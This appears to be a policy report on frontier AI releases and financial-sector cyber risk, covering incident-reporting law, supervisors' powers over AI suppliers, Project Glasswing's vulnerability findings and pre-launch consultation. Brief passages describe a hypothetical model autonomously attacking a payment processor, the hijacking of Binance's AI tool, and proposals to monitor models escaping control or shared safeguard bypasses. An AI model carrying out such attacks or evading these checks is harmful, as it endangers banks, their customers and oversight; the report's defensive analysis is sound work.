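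Whether the developer would have to report the attack depends first on how much of it the attacker did himself, because California's cyberattack provision applies only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The model arguably did so if the attacker gave it a goal and left it alone for 15 hours, but not if he approved each step. Many real attacks would probably fall somewhere in between.

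Whether an attack meets the damage threshold also depends on what counts as property. Courts often distinguish damage to property from purely financial losses such as missed sales. Suppose an attack causes $400 million in stolen money, ruined data and damaged systems, and another $1.6 billion in lost sales and extra borrowing costs. If only the $400 million counts, the attack falls well short of the $1 billion threshold in California and in the FRONTIER Act, but if all the losses count, it reaches twice that threshold. The losses can be spread across several firms, but they must come from a single incident. Three attacks costing $700 million each might therefore fall below the threshold, even if the attacker used the same model and exploit each time.

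The EU's definition of a serious incident includes "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which signatories of the code must report within two days. But the processor was running again after three days, so the developer could argue that the disruption was reversible. It could also argue that the processor isn't critical infrastructure, because the EU directive that defines the term for this purpose lists banks, trading venues and clearing houses but doesn't name payment processors. Signatories must also report serious harm to property, within 15 days, but whether this applies again depends on whether lost sales count as such harm.

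The developer must also find out that the attacker used its model. The processor may not know, and an attacker who used several accounts or a stolen copy would be hard to trace.

A developer that has signed the EU code would have to delay a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. In California, a developer would have to delay only if its own framework required it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release, but only after finding that the danger was imminent.

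| Law | Assess the risk? | Report the attack? | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Unclear: the halt was temporary and lost sales may not count | If the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if the model could attack without oversight | Only if it did so and property losses exceeded $1 billion | If the developer's own framework requires it |
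| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, probably even if the model only helped a hacker | Only if property losses exceeded $1 billion | If the Commerce Secretary orders it |

So a developer could obey every current law, release the model and still have no clear duty to report a $2 billion attack. Legislators could remove much of the doubt with a simple change, making any attack reportable if it stopped an important payment service for more than a few hours, regardless of the losses or whether a human directed the attack.

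### How financial supervisors reach technology suppliers

Financial supervisors can influence a bank's suppliers through the bank, which remains responsible for work it outsources. A supervisor can tell the bank to negotiate a better contract, find a second supplier or stop using a risky one. Some supervisors also have a newer power to deal with important suppliers directly.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, banks must keep a register of their technology contracts, check whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave a supplier that handles important work. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system. They consider how many important institutions rely on it, how much harm its failure would do and how hard it would be to replace.

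A designated supplier must answer supervisors' questions and allow inspections, and supervisors can fine it if it refuses. But they can only recommend changes to how it operates. If it ignores a serious recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service, which would be difficult if banks can't easily replace the supplier.

European supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025 and update it each year. The first list had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Supervisors can therefore oversee some frontier models indirectly, through the cloud companies that offer them to banks, but Amazon doesn't decide when Anthropic launches a model. Google both develops models and runs a designated cloud business, though the designation covers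 the services it sells to financial firms.

The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators can then set rules for those services, investigate the supplier and, in serious cases, stop it from providing them. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In a January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

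In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank supervisors examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself, without designating the company first. Congress wrote the law with tasks such as sorting cheques and bookkeeping in mind. A model that checks transactions for fraud looks similar enough to be covered, but it's less clear that the law covers a model that helps a bank's engineers find software flaws. The federal supervisor of credit unions has no comparable power.

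The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators led by the Treasury secretary, can designate some nonbank companies for Federal Reserve supervision. A company qualifies only if its failure or activities threaten the country's financial stability and at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from AI, so they wouldn't qualify even if every American bank depended on them. The council's rules are also politically unstable. Mehta notes that the council tightened its approach to designation in 2023 and proposed reversing part of that change in 2026.

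By early 2026, no stand-alone AI developer was publicly known to have been designated under the European, British or American regimes. If the UK designated Anthropic, the Bank of England could ask whether the company's service to banks would survive an outage. But the attacker in the payment case used a model that the processor may never have bought. None of these regimes gives a financial supervisor a general power to delay that model's release, even if its developer is designated.

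Mehta proposes a new category, the "systemically important AI institution", modelled on the extra rules for the world's largest banks. It would apply to AI companies whose failure or compromise would have wide consequences. The extra safeguards would depend partly on a measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many other systems and users it can affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the three gives the score. If C is 100 and A is 0.8, the score is 8 when R is 0.1 and 40 when R is 0.5. A developer would therefore need stronger safeguards as more companies came to rely on the same model, even if the model's abilities hadn't changed.

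This addresses something that capability tests miss, but Mehta designed the system for models that companies use internally and would extend it to public releases only later. The formula also measures the reach of the model itself, so it would miss a small group of hackers who use a model to attack a program that hundreds of banks share.

### What the Financial Stability Board asks of banks

FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* describes 12 sound practices that the Financial Stability Board published in draft for comment in June 2026. The first four cover how a bank governs its use of AI as a whole, the next six cover managing risks as the bank develops and uses an AI system, and the last two cover cyber risk, technology risk and outside suppliers.

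The board wants directors and senior managers to use the practices when they decide on strategy, technology and risk. It also wants banks and supervisors to share more information, including across borders. It did not intend the practices as an international standard or write them to deal directly with frontier models, though it thought some would help with those models.

A bank that follows the practices should know where it uses AI and what could go wrong, but it will still depend on the developer to tell it about an upcoming launch.

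### When a model disappears

AI regulators may need to shut down a dangerous model quickly, while financial supervisors want the services that banks depend on to keep running. These aims conflicted in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers.

Under DORA, a bank's contract for an important technology service must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service going while the bank moves elsewhere. The bank must also have an exit plan. In the UK, a designated supplier must prepare for an orderly end to its services. American supervisors issued guidance in 2023 asking banks to plan for the end of a supplier contract, but the guidance isn't legally binding.

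These rules work reasonably well when a developer retires an old model with months of notice, but much less well when an order takes effect in 90 minutes. A contract can't oblige a developer to break the law, so the bank may not get the promised transition period when it needs it most. The bank therefore needs a replacement that it has already tested with its own data.

Even good exit plans can fail if every bank uses them at once. Suppose one developer's models handle 60% of banks' AI security work and another's handle 25%. If the first developer's models disappear and all its customers switch to the second, the second must handle 85% of the work, more than three times its usual load, and may have to turn banks away. A supervisor would see the problem only by comparing all the banks' plans.

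The FRONTIER Act could make a shutdown less disruptive because an emergency order could apply to particular users or uses. The Commerce Secretary could cut off the public but let banks' security teams keep using the model. The Secretary would also have to set a timetable for compliance and, unless the danger was too urgent, give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. But the only official the Secretary would have to consult is the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security, who would have no duty to find out which banks were using the model.

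## Has giving defenders early access protected critical systems?

Early access has led to repairs in software that banks, hospitals and power companies use, but there is no public evidence that it stopped a serious attack on any of them. By November 2026, only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a fix. The attacks that became more common that autumn mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys. Searching for unknown software flaws does little to remove such weaknesses.

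### The theory of a head start

A developer gives its model to selected defenders, who find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Attackers can't use a flaw against a firm that has installed the fix, however good their models later become, so even a short lead can have a lasting benefit. The benefit depends on how long the lead lasts, how fast firms install the fixes, and how many exposed firms the fixes reach.

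Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's limited release on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the general public 63 days later. Defenders' lead over public models was probably shorter than that, because GPT-5.5 came out that spring and was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. But both public models had safeguards, so a criminal would prefer an open-weight model. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, as in evidence the Bank of England cited, one would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early December. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models this capable within six to twelve months.

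The patching formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much these leads help. Suppose again that 400 banks share a flaw and 5% of those still exposed install the fix each day. If the fix had been ready on 7 April, about 16 banks would still have been exposed when Fable 5 came out. But someone first had to find the flaw and write the fix. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The table below adds 30 days, which is a guess, for finding and checking the flaw, and treats the rest of the lead as time to install the fix.

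| When the lead ends | Days left to install the fix | Exposed at 5% a day | Exposed at 2.5% a day | Exposed at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 goes on general sale (63 days) | 19 | 151 | 247 | 330 |
| An open model catches up in four months (122 days) | 78 | 7 | 56 | 183 |
| An open model catches up in eight months (244 days) | 200 | 0 | 3 | 54 |

The calculation assumes that attackers can't find the flaw during the defenders' lead but find it immediately afterwards. It also ignores the few extra weeks some partners had before the announcement. Even so, it shows why two months is a short lead. Finding and fixing the flaw takes 44 of the 63 days, so more than a third of even the quicker banks are still exposed at the end. With eight months, most banks have time to finish, but the slowest organisations, such as hospitals with old equipment, may not.

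Each more capable model can also find flaws that earlier ones missed, which defenders then need to fix. GPT-6 Astra's staggered launch gave defenders only a few days of early access, so even a bank that had installed every fix from the spring would have had little time to address any new flaws Astra could find before its wider release.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic scans open-source software itself, and its partners scan their own code. Outsiders can follow the open-source work on a public dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

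| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this outside check, often because the maintainers preferred to receive them that way. A flaw is listed as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but a bank that hasn't installed the fix is still exposed.

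In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse, since the software industry normally allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. The excuse is weaker five months later, because the share of reported flaws with a patch is still about 12%, although many of the reports are recent.

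VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts fewer fixes, only 217 in total and 15 since early September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures come from Anthropic's own records. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, worked out why the dashboard's total is higher. The 217 are flaws that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed, while the dashboard's 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The dashboard's total in early September was 421, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By that measure, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in the two months when VulnCheck counted 15, but Anthropic reported new flaws far faster than maintainers fixed them.

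Many of the flaws may also matter less than Anthropic's totals suggest. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used by a wide range of other software, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and rated the other six as low severity. Reviewing false alarms takes time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws.

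The pace of patching therefore depends on how quickly people can work, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That model was already on general sale, so a good deal of defensive work did not need early access. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches too, though The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites research in which two security companies found that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

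The partners' own results are much larger but harder to check. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws and considered 400 of them serious. From April to July, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Anthropic based that figure on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. It did not say how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners had fixed, which a bank running their software needs to know.

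VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that users installed the fixes in time, or that attackers never had much interest in most of the flaws. Exploitation would be rare if giving defenders a head start had worked, but also if the danger had been exaggerated.

### What finance gained

Banks have benefited most clearly from fixes to shared software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. The maintainers fixed it, and once affected devices are updated, the fix protects customers of small banks as well as those of JPMorganChase. Anthropic's public list also includes flaws in the Linux kernel, the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library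 OpenSSL, which banks commonly use.

At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is the most concrete example of a bank avoiding a loss, but it involved detecting fraud rather than fixing a software flaw. The amount is also much smaller than the losses that worry financial supervisors.

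Neither Anthropic nor the banks have published how many flaws were found in the banks' own software or how many the banks fixed. Sector-wide totals would help attackers little, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether banks gained more than a few useful tools.

### Who received protection first

Large banks got access before most utilities and hospitals, which joined 56 days after the first announcement, when the programme expanded from about 50 to about 200 organisations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the first group included no power, water, healthcare or telecoms organisations. The new partners first had to pass security checks, and ten days after the expansion the US export-control order effectively halted the programme. Some of them may have hardly used the model before Fable 5 became public.

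The expansion also gave access to NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than the 200 organisations in the project.

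Many of the new partners were vendors, so large banks were not necessarily better protected than small ones. Suppose 1,000 community banks use an accounts system that a vendor runs on its own computers. If the vendor finds and fixes a flaw, all 1,000 are safe from that flaw on the same day, while a large bank with its own 40-year-old software may still be testing a fix. The community banks would do worse if the vendor had no early access, or if each bank had to install the fix itself. No public data shows how often either happened.

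Since 6 October, smaller organisations have had a more direct route. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a programme in which operators of critical infrastructure can apply for "Defense Access", which covers work such as analysing flaws and responding to attacks. "Red Team Access" adds permission to practise attacks. "Specialized Access", the least restricted tier, is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet that group.

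The Hacker News reported that in a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 under the Defense Access tier and none under Red Team Access. A rural hospital with Defense Access can find out whether a flaw is real, but would probably need the next tier to see how far an attacker could get. It would also need somebody with the time and skill to do the work, which early access does not provide.

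### The attacks of autumn 2026

Defenders seemed to be ahead for most of the year. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless expected AI to favour attackers for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. In early November, the NCSC's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had still not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws found, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported.

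Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It based this on incident reports from organisations in several sectors and gave no count. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used programs that security teams had built to test their own defences. They ran these programs on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. Some resellers may have been selling access to frontier models, so the attackers may have used those too, but the attacks did not depend on frontier models' special abilities. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

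This complicates the case for giving defenders a head start. Glasswing's partners were racing to fix unknown flaws before an open model could find them, while attackers used weaker open models to find passwords and connections that firms had left unprotected. An open model can cause trouble without matching Mythos Preview if it can keep trying known methods against thousands of firms. However, the attacks were easy to detect, so a bank with a good security team had a fair chance of stopping them.

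Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count can overstate the number of break-ins, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many firms to file a report. The count also doesn't show whether the attackers used a frontier model, an open model or no AI.

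On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Of the warnings, this is the most relevant to power companies and hospitals, but it doesn't establish how often the attacks succeeded or whether a frontier model was responsible. The FBI had earlier warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the attack program that the NCSC saw most often, so these campaigns may involve some of the same cheap tools.

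The largest loss, the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, had the least to do with new models. The FBI blamed North Korea for the hack, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

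If Segal is right, fixing every flaw that Mythos Preview found would probably not have prevented the theft. The theft still matters for release decisions because banks are connecting AI tools to their systems too, and a thief who takes over one of these tools gets whatever access the bank gave the tool. A developer could reduce that risk by making its models harder to hijack, which is a separate measure from giving defenders early access.

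### What comparison would settle it

The rise in attacks doesn't show that early access failed. Without Glasswing, attackers might have had thousands more flaws to exploit, and attacks might have risen faster. Better detection and more willingness to report incidents could also account for some of the rise.

The absence of a financial crisis is even weaker evidence that early access worked. Suppose the chance of an AI-related banking crisis between April and December was 2% without the programme and 1% with it. The programme would have halved the risk, but the chance of avoiding a crisis would have risen only from 98% to 99%, so the absence of one would give us almost no help in judging whether the programme had made a difference.

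A better test would compare similar firms that got protection at different times. Suppose 100 banks whose vendors joined an early-access program in April had ten break-ins in the six months before and 20 in the six months after, while 100 similar banks whose vendors joined in October went from ten to 30 over the same periods. Break-ins doubled in the first group, but early access would appear to have prevented about ten more.

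Comparing banks that had early access with banks that did not would require care, because Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. JPMorganChase spends more on security than a community bank and is also a more attractive target. And when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes shared software, banks without early access benefit too, so the comparison would understate what the programme achieved.

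Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying flaws instead of firms. They could give the best open-weight model of the day the versions of programs from before Glasswing, and count how many of the since-repaired flaws it finds. If it found 60 out of 100, attackers could by then have found those 60 too. Researchers could then ask banks, hospitals and utilities when they installed each fix. If most firms had installed the fixes before an open model could find the flaws, that would be good evidence that the head start worked.

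Some of the data for this already exists. Anthropic publishes a ledger containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check the details against it. However, the dates come from Anthropic's own records, and Garrity found that the company had updated the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. The dates when organizations installed fixes are harder to get, since each organization keeps its own records, and a hospital that fixed a flaw six months late has little reason to disclose it.

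## Who should be consulted before a launch, and with what power?

Security agencies, sector supervisors, infrastructure operators, auditors and the public all know things a developer doesn't, but they shouldn't have equal power over a launch. Operators mainly need notice so they can prepare. Supervisors and auditors should be able to give advice that the developer must answer in public. One public authority could reasonably impose a short, fixed delay, but a veto needs to be set out in law and open to appeal. The evidence for these judgements comes mostly from other industries.

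### Five candidates

Ziosi and colleagues point out that a company decides which outsiders to engage with and how much risk to accept during the planning stage of risk management. If nobody from a bank or hospital takes part at that stage, the company may later run careful tests of the wrong things.

Security agencies know what attackers can already do, which a developer can't easily find out. This matters because holding a model back achieves little if a hostile state already has an equally good tool, but a launch could change a great deal if no attacker has one. However, an agency that also attacks foreign networks may prefer that certain flaws stay open.

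Financial supervisors have confidential data on every firm they oversee. They may know that 200 banks run the same program, or that several large banks plan to replace their payment systems in the week of the launch. Supervisors of power, water and health services know similar things about their own sectors. But most supervisors have few AI specialists, and people blame them far more for a crisis than for a useful model that arrived late, so they may ask for too much delay. A developer can't consult every country's supervisors separately. The Financial Stability Board, which has already asked governments to support safe release, could collect their views.

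Infrastructure operators know what can break in their own systems. An engineer at a clearing house, for example, can say how long it takes to switch to the backup system and which repairs have to wait until the weekend. But operators also have business interests. A bank might want a launch delayed because a competitor plans to build a product on the model.

Independent auditors know how to check a developer's claims, such as how well a filter works, and those who work with several developers can compare them. They usually know much less about payments or hospital equipment, and the company they are checking often pays them.

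Members of the public know how an outage would affect them, and they bear losses that the other groups may not mention. A bank might count three days without card payments as lost fees, but a customer without savings might be unable to buy food. Secrecy makes it almost impossible to consult the public about a particular unreleased model. But legislators, consumer groups or a panel of citizens could help set limits in advance, such as how long a payment outage people would tolerate in exchange for better medical research.

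### From notice to veto

An outsider could have any of five powers, which take progressively more control away from the developer:

1. **Notice:** the developer tells the outsider when the launch will happen and what kind of danger to expect.
2. **Advice:** the developer must hear the outsider's view before deciding, but can ignore it.
3. **Published reply:** the developer must state publicly which advice it rejected and why.
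4. **Fixed delay:** the outsider can hold up the launch once, for a set period such as 14 days.
5. **Veto:** the launch can't go ahead until the outsider agrees.

At most AI companies, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything", according to *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Most outsiders are therefore on the second step at best. If the developer had to publish a reply to outsiders' warnings, it would still make the decision, but a good warning would be embarrassing to ignore.

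It may seem safest to give all five groups a veto, but they would then block many good launches. Suppose each group wrongly objects to 10% of safe launches and correctly objects to 70% of dangerous ones, and that they judge independently:

| Rule | Safe launches blocked | Dangerous launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One group decides | 10% | 70% |
| Any one of the five can block | 41% | 99.8% |
| Three of the five must object | 0.9% | 84% |

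On these made-up figures, a majority vote is better than a single decision-maker in both respects. But if all five groups rely on the developer's tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the advantage will shrink. And if only the operators know that a payment program can't be repaired in time, the other four groups would outvote them. A published reply handles this better than a vote, because the developer has to answer a well-informed objection even if only one group raises it.

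### Two weeks' notice of a cryptography result

Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026, and the publication is an example of consultation about a risk to many sectors at once. Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods in common use, so organisations are moving to "post-quantum" replacements. Several of these depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If the replacements were weak too, banks would be spending years moving to another insecure system.

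Anthropic shared its results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. The panel published its assessment two weeks later, on the same day Anthropic published the research. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) names no bank or financial supervisor among those who saw the results early.

The main result was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems that have a regular algebraic structure. If the number of steps in an attack grows like 2ⁿ, where n is a measure of size, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The number of steps in the new attack grows more like n raised to the power log n, which rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These figures leave out other factors, which are enormous here. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few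 for the attack to work at the sizes in the current US standards. The standards also gain strength by adding more components while keeping n at 256, so the slower growth does not directly apply to them.

The panel therefore advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. It recommended that they choose the highest security level they can support, consider combining methods based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, and urged standards bodies to approve more varied alternatives even if they were less efficient. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had put into them.

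Three days after the results were published, NIST (2026), whose post-quantum standards were in question, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. It told organisations to speed up their move to them, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It is unclear whether NIST saw the results before publication. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) also reported that the research posed no practical risk to current security.

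The panel could only advise, and Anthropic could have published without it. But a bank that read about a new attack on 30 November could read an expert assessment the same day. Anthropic had done something similar in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that no production system used. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. The designers, who had had weeks to check the mathematics, withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public.

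The panel could study one fixed result and work out what it would let an attacker do. Two weeks of reviewing a new model would leave far more unknown, because nobody can list everything that users will do with it. The lattice example is therefore better evidence that experts can keep a secret for two weeks than that they could judge a model in that time. However, releasing a hosted model is easier to reverse than publishing a proof, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the model.

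### A second set of findings, kept secret

Anthropic and OpenAI handled another discovery very differently, consulting the US government on what to disclose and when. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government. They did not name the affected methods or publish how they had found the weaknesses, but said the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

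Three days earlier, US agencies had announced the discoveries and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Some infrastructure companies knew more. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials or companies had briefed Cloudflare but said he couldn't give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, two of the most common cryptographic methods, were affected. A small bank could follow this advice without being able to check it.

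Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this secrecy did harm. The experts who understood the problem had reportedly agreed not to talk, so everyone else had to guess. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush to replace their cryptography and cause outages, as banks might by rushing patches. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers, letting them speak publicly, and having NIST speak for the government instead of the NSA, which also breaks codes.

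The lattice results caused much less alarm, but they posed no practical threat, while the secret findings concerned cryptography already in use. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that openness works better. If the companies had published a working attack on banks' encryption, a panel's calm assessment would have helped very little. The companies could still have let more independent experts examine the secret findings without publishing the method.

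### Objections and answers

Notifying more people makes leaks of unpatched flaws more likely, and even a warning that describes no flaws can contain clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA had flagged and inferred that the secret discovery might affect certain 256-bit elliptic curves. A notice should therefore also cover unaffected systems. The leak risk also depends more on how many people know than on how much power they have. A developer could safely give one trusted authority the power to delay a launch, but a notice to 4,000 banks would almost certainly become public.

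Some recipients could also make money from the warning. A trader who knew that a model was about to expose serious flaws in a company's software could sell the company's shares before the launch. The December announcement on cryptography caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Supervisors already keep secrets that could move markets, such as which bank is close to failing. Banks are riskier recipients because they also trade, so a developer should tell their security staff, record who was told, and keep the period before the public announcement short to leave less time for profiting from the warning.

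A large bank consulted before a launch gets a head start on repairs, and even if it is honest, it may also persuade the developer to first protect the software it uses. Consulting the vendors that serve small banks would reduce this advantage, and so would publishing a list, after the launch, of everyone who was consulted, but neither measure would remove it completely.

Those who check a company may also become too close to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. They suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays their pension. Mehta, whose proposal for "systemically important" AI companies came up earlier, would also make officials disclose private meetings and wait before taking jobs at AI companies.

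Mehta also warns of the opposite danger, that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers, demand hidden access or punish a company it dislikes. This objection applies most to security agencies with a veto. Governments can address it by collecting only the data needed for safety, letting courts review decisions, and making the powers expire unless legislators renew them. Without such limits, a bank in London might reasonably trust a model less after the NSA had approved it.

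Delay can hurt defenders as well as attackers. The Reuters report says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and one source said Anthropic lost nearly two months. The sources were anonymous, and the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a two-month pause uses up about two thirds of the lead, while a fixed 14-day delay would use about a sixth. A delay would also do less harm if it held up only the public launch and let defenders keep using the model.

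Foreign rivals and developers of open-weight models might not take part in consultation. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters about the NSA's plans. This objection is strong against a long veto on one country's companies but weak against notice or advice, because a bank that repairs its software before an American launch is also better protected against a Chinese model that could find the same flaws. Consultation on an open-weight model has to happen before its release, because the developer can't recall it.

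These objections suggest a different holder and a different limit for each power:

| Power | Best holder | Most serious objection | Limit that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Operators and supervisors | Leaks and trading on the news | No details of flaws, and a short period before the announcement |
| Advice | Supervisors, operators and security agencies | Advantage for insiders | Seats for small firms' vendors |
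| Published reply | Supervisors and auditors | The reply may reveal a flaw | Publication once a fix is ready |
| Fixed delay | One public authority | Lost time for defenders | One use per launch, with defenders keeping access |
| Veto | An authority that answers to a court | Political abuse, and rivals who don't take part | Only for severe and imminent danger |

### An early-warning system modelled on bank regulation

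Three proposals from 2026 describe in more detail how outsiders could check developers. Mehta's has two layers. In the first, "finders" such as company testers or outside researchers report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and failures of a model's safety training. A government coordinator ranks the reports by how much damage is possible and whether anything has gone wrong yet, then sends them to groups of defenders who have agreed in advance what they will do, such as disconnecting a system from the network.

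The coordinator would also look for problems that one company can't see. It would raise an alarm if the same way around the safeguards worked on two companies' models in the same month. This would matter to a bank using the second company's model as a backup for the first. Mehta proposes defender groups for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. None is for finance, but a financial supervisor could join the cyber group.

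The second layer sets how much protection a model needs. It uses the score described earlier for how much damage a misbehaving model could do, another for how consistently the model behaves safely under attack, and a third for how thoroughly people have tested it:

CRTH = Σ (h × ι × α)

Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) are the total hours testers work, with each tester's hours (h) multiplied by scores for the tester's independence (ι) and access (α). Mehta suggests an α of 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for someone who can only use it as a customer would. A fully independent tester's 200 hours would therefore count as 200 with full access but 40 with customer access. A company with a low total would have to accept stronger safeguards, such as a slower rollout or an independent audit.

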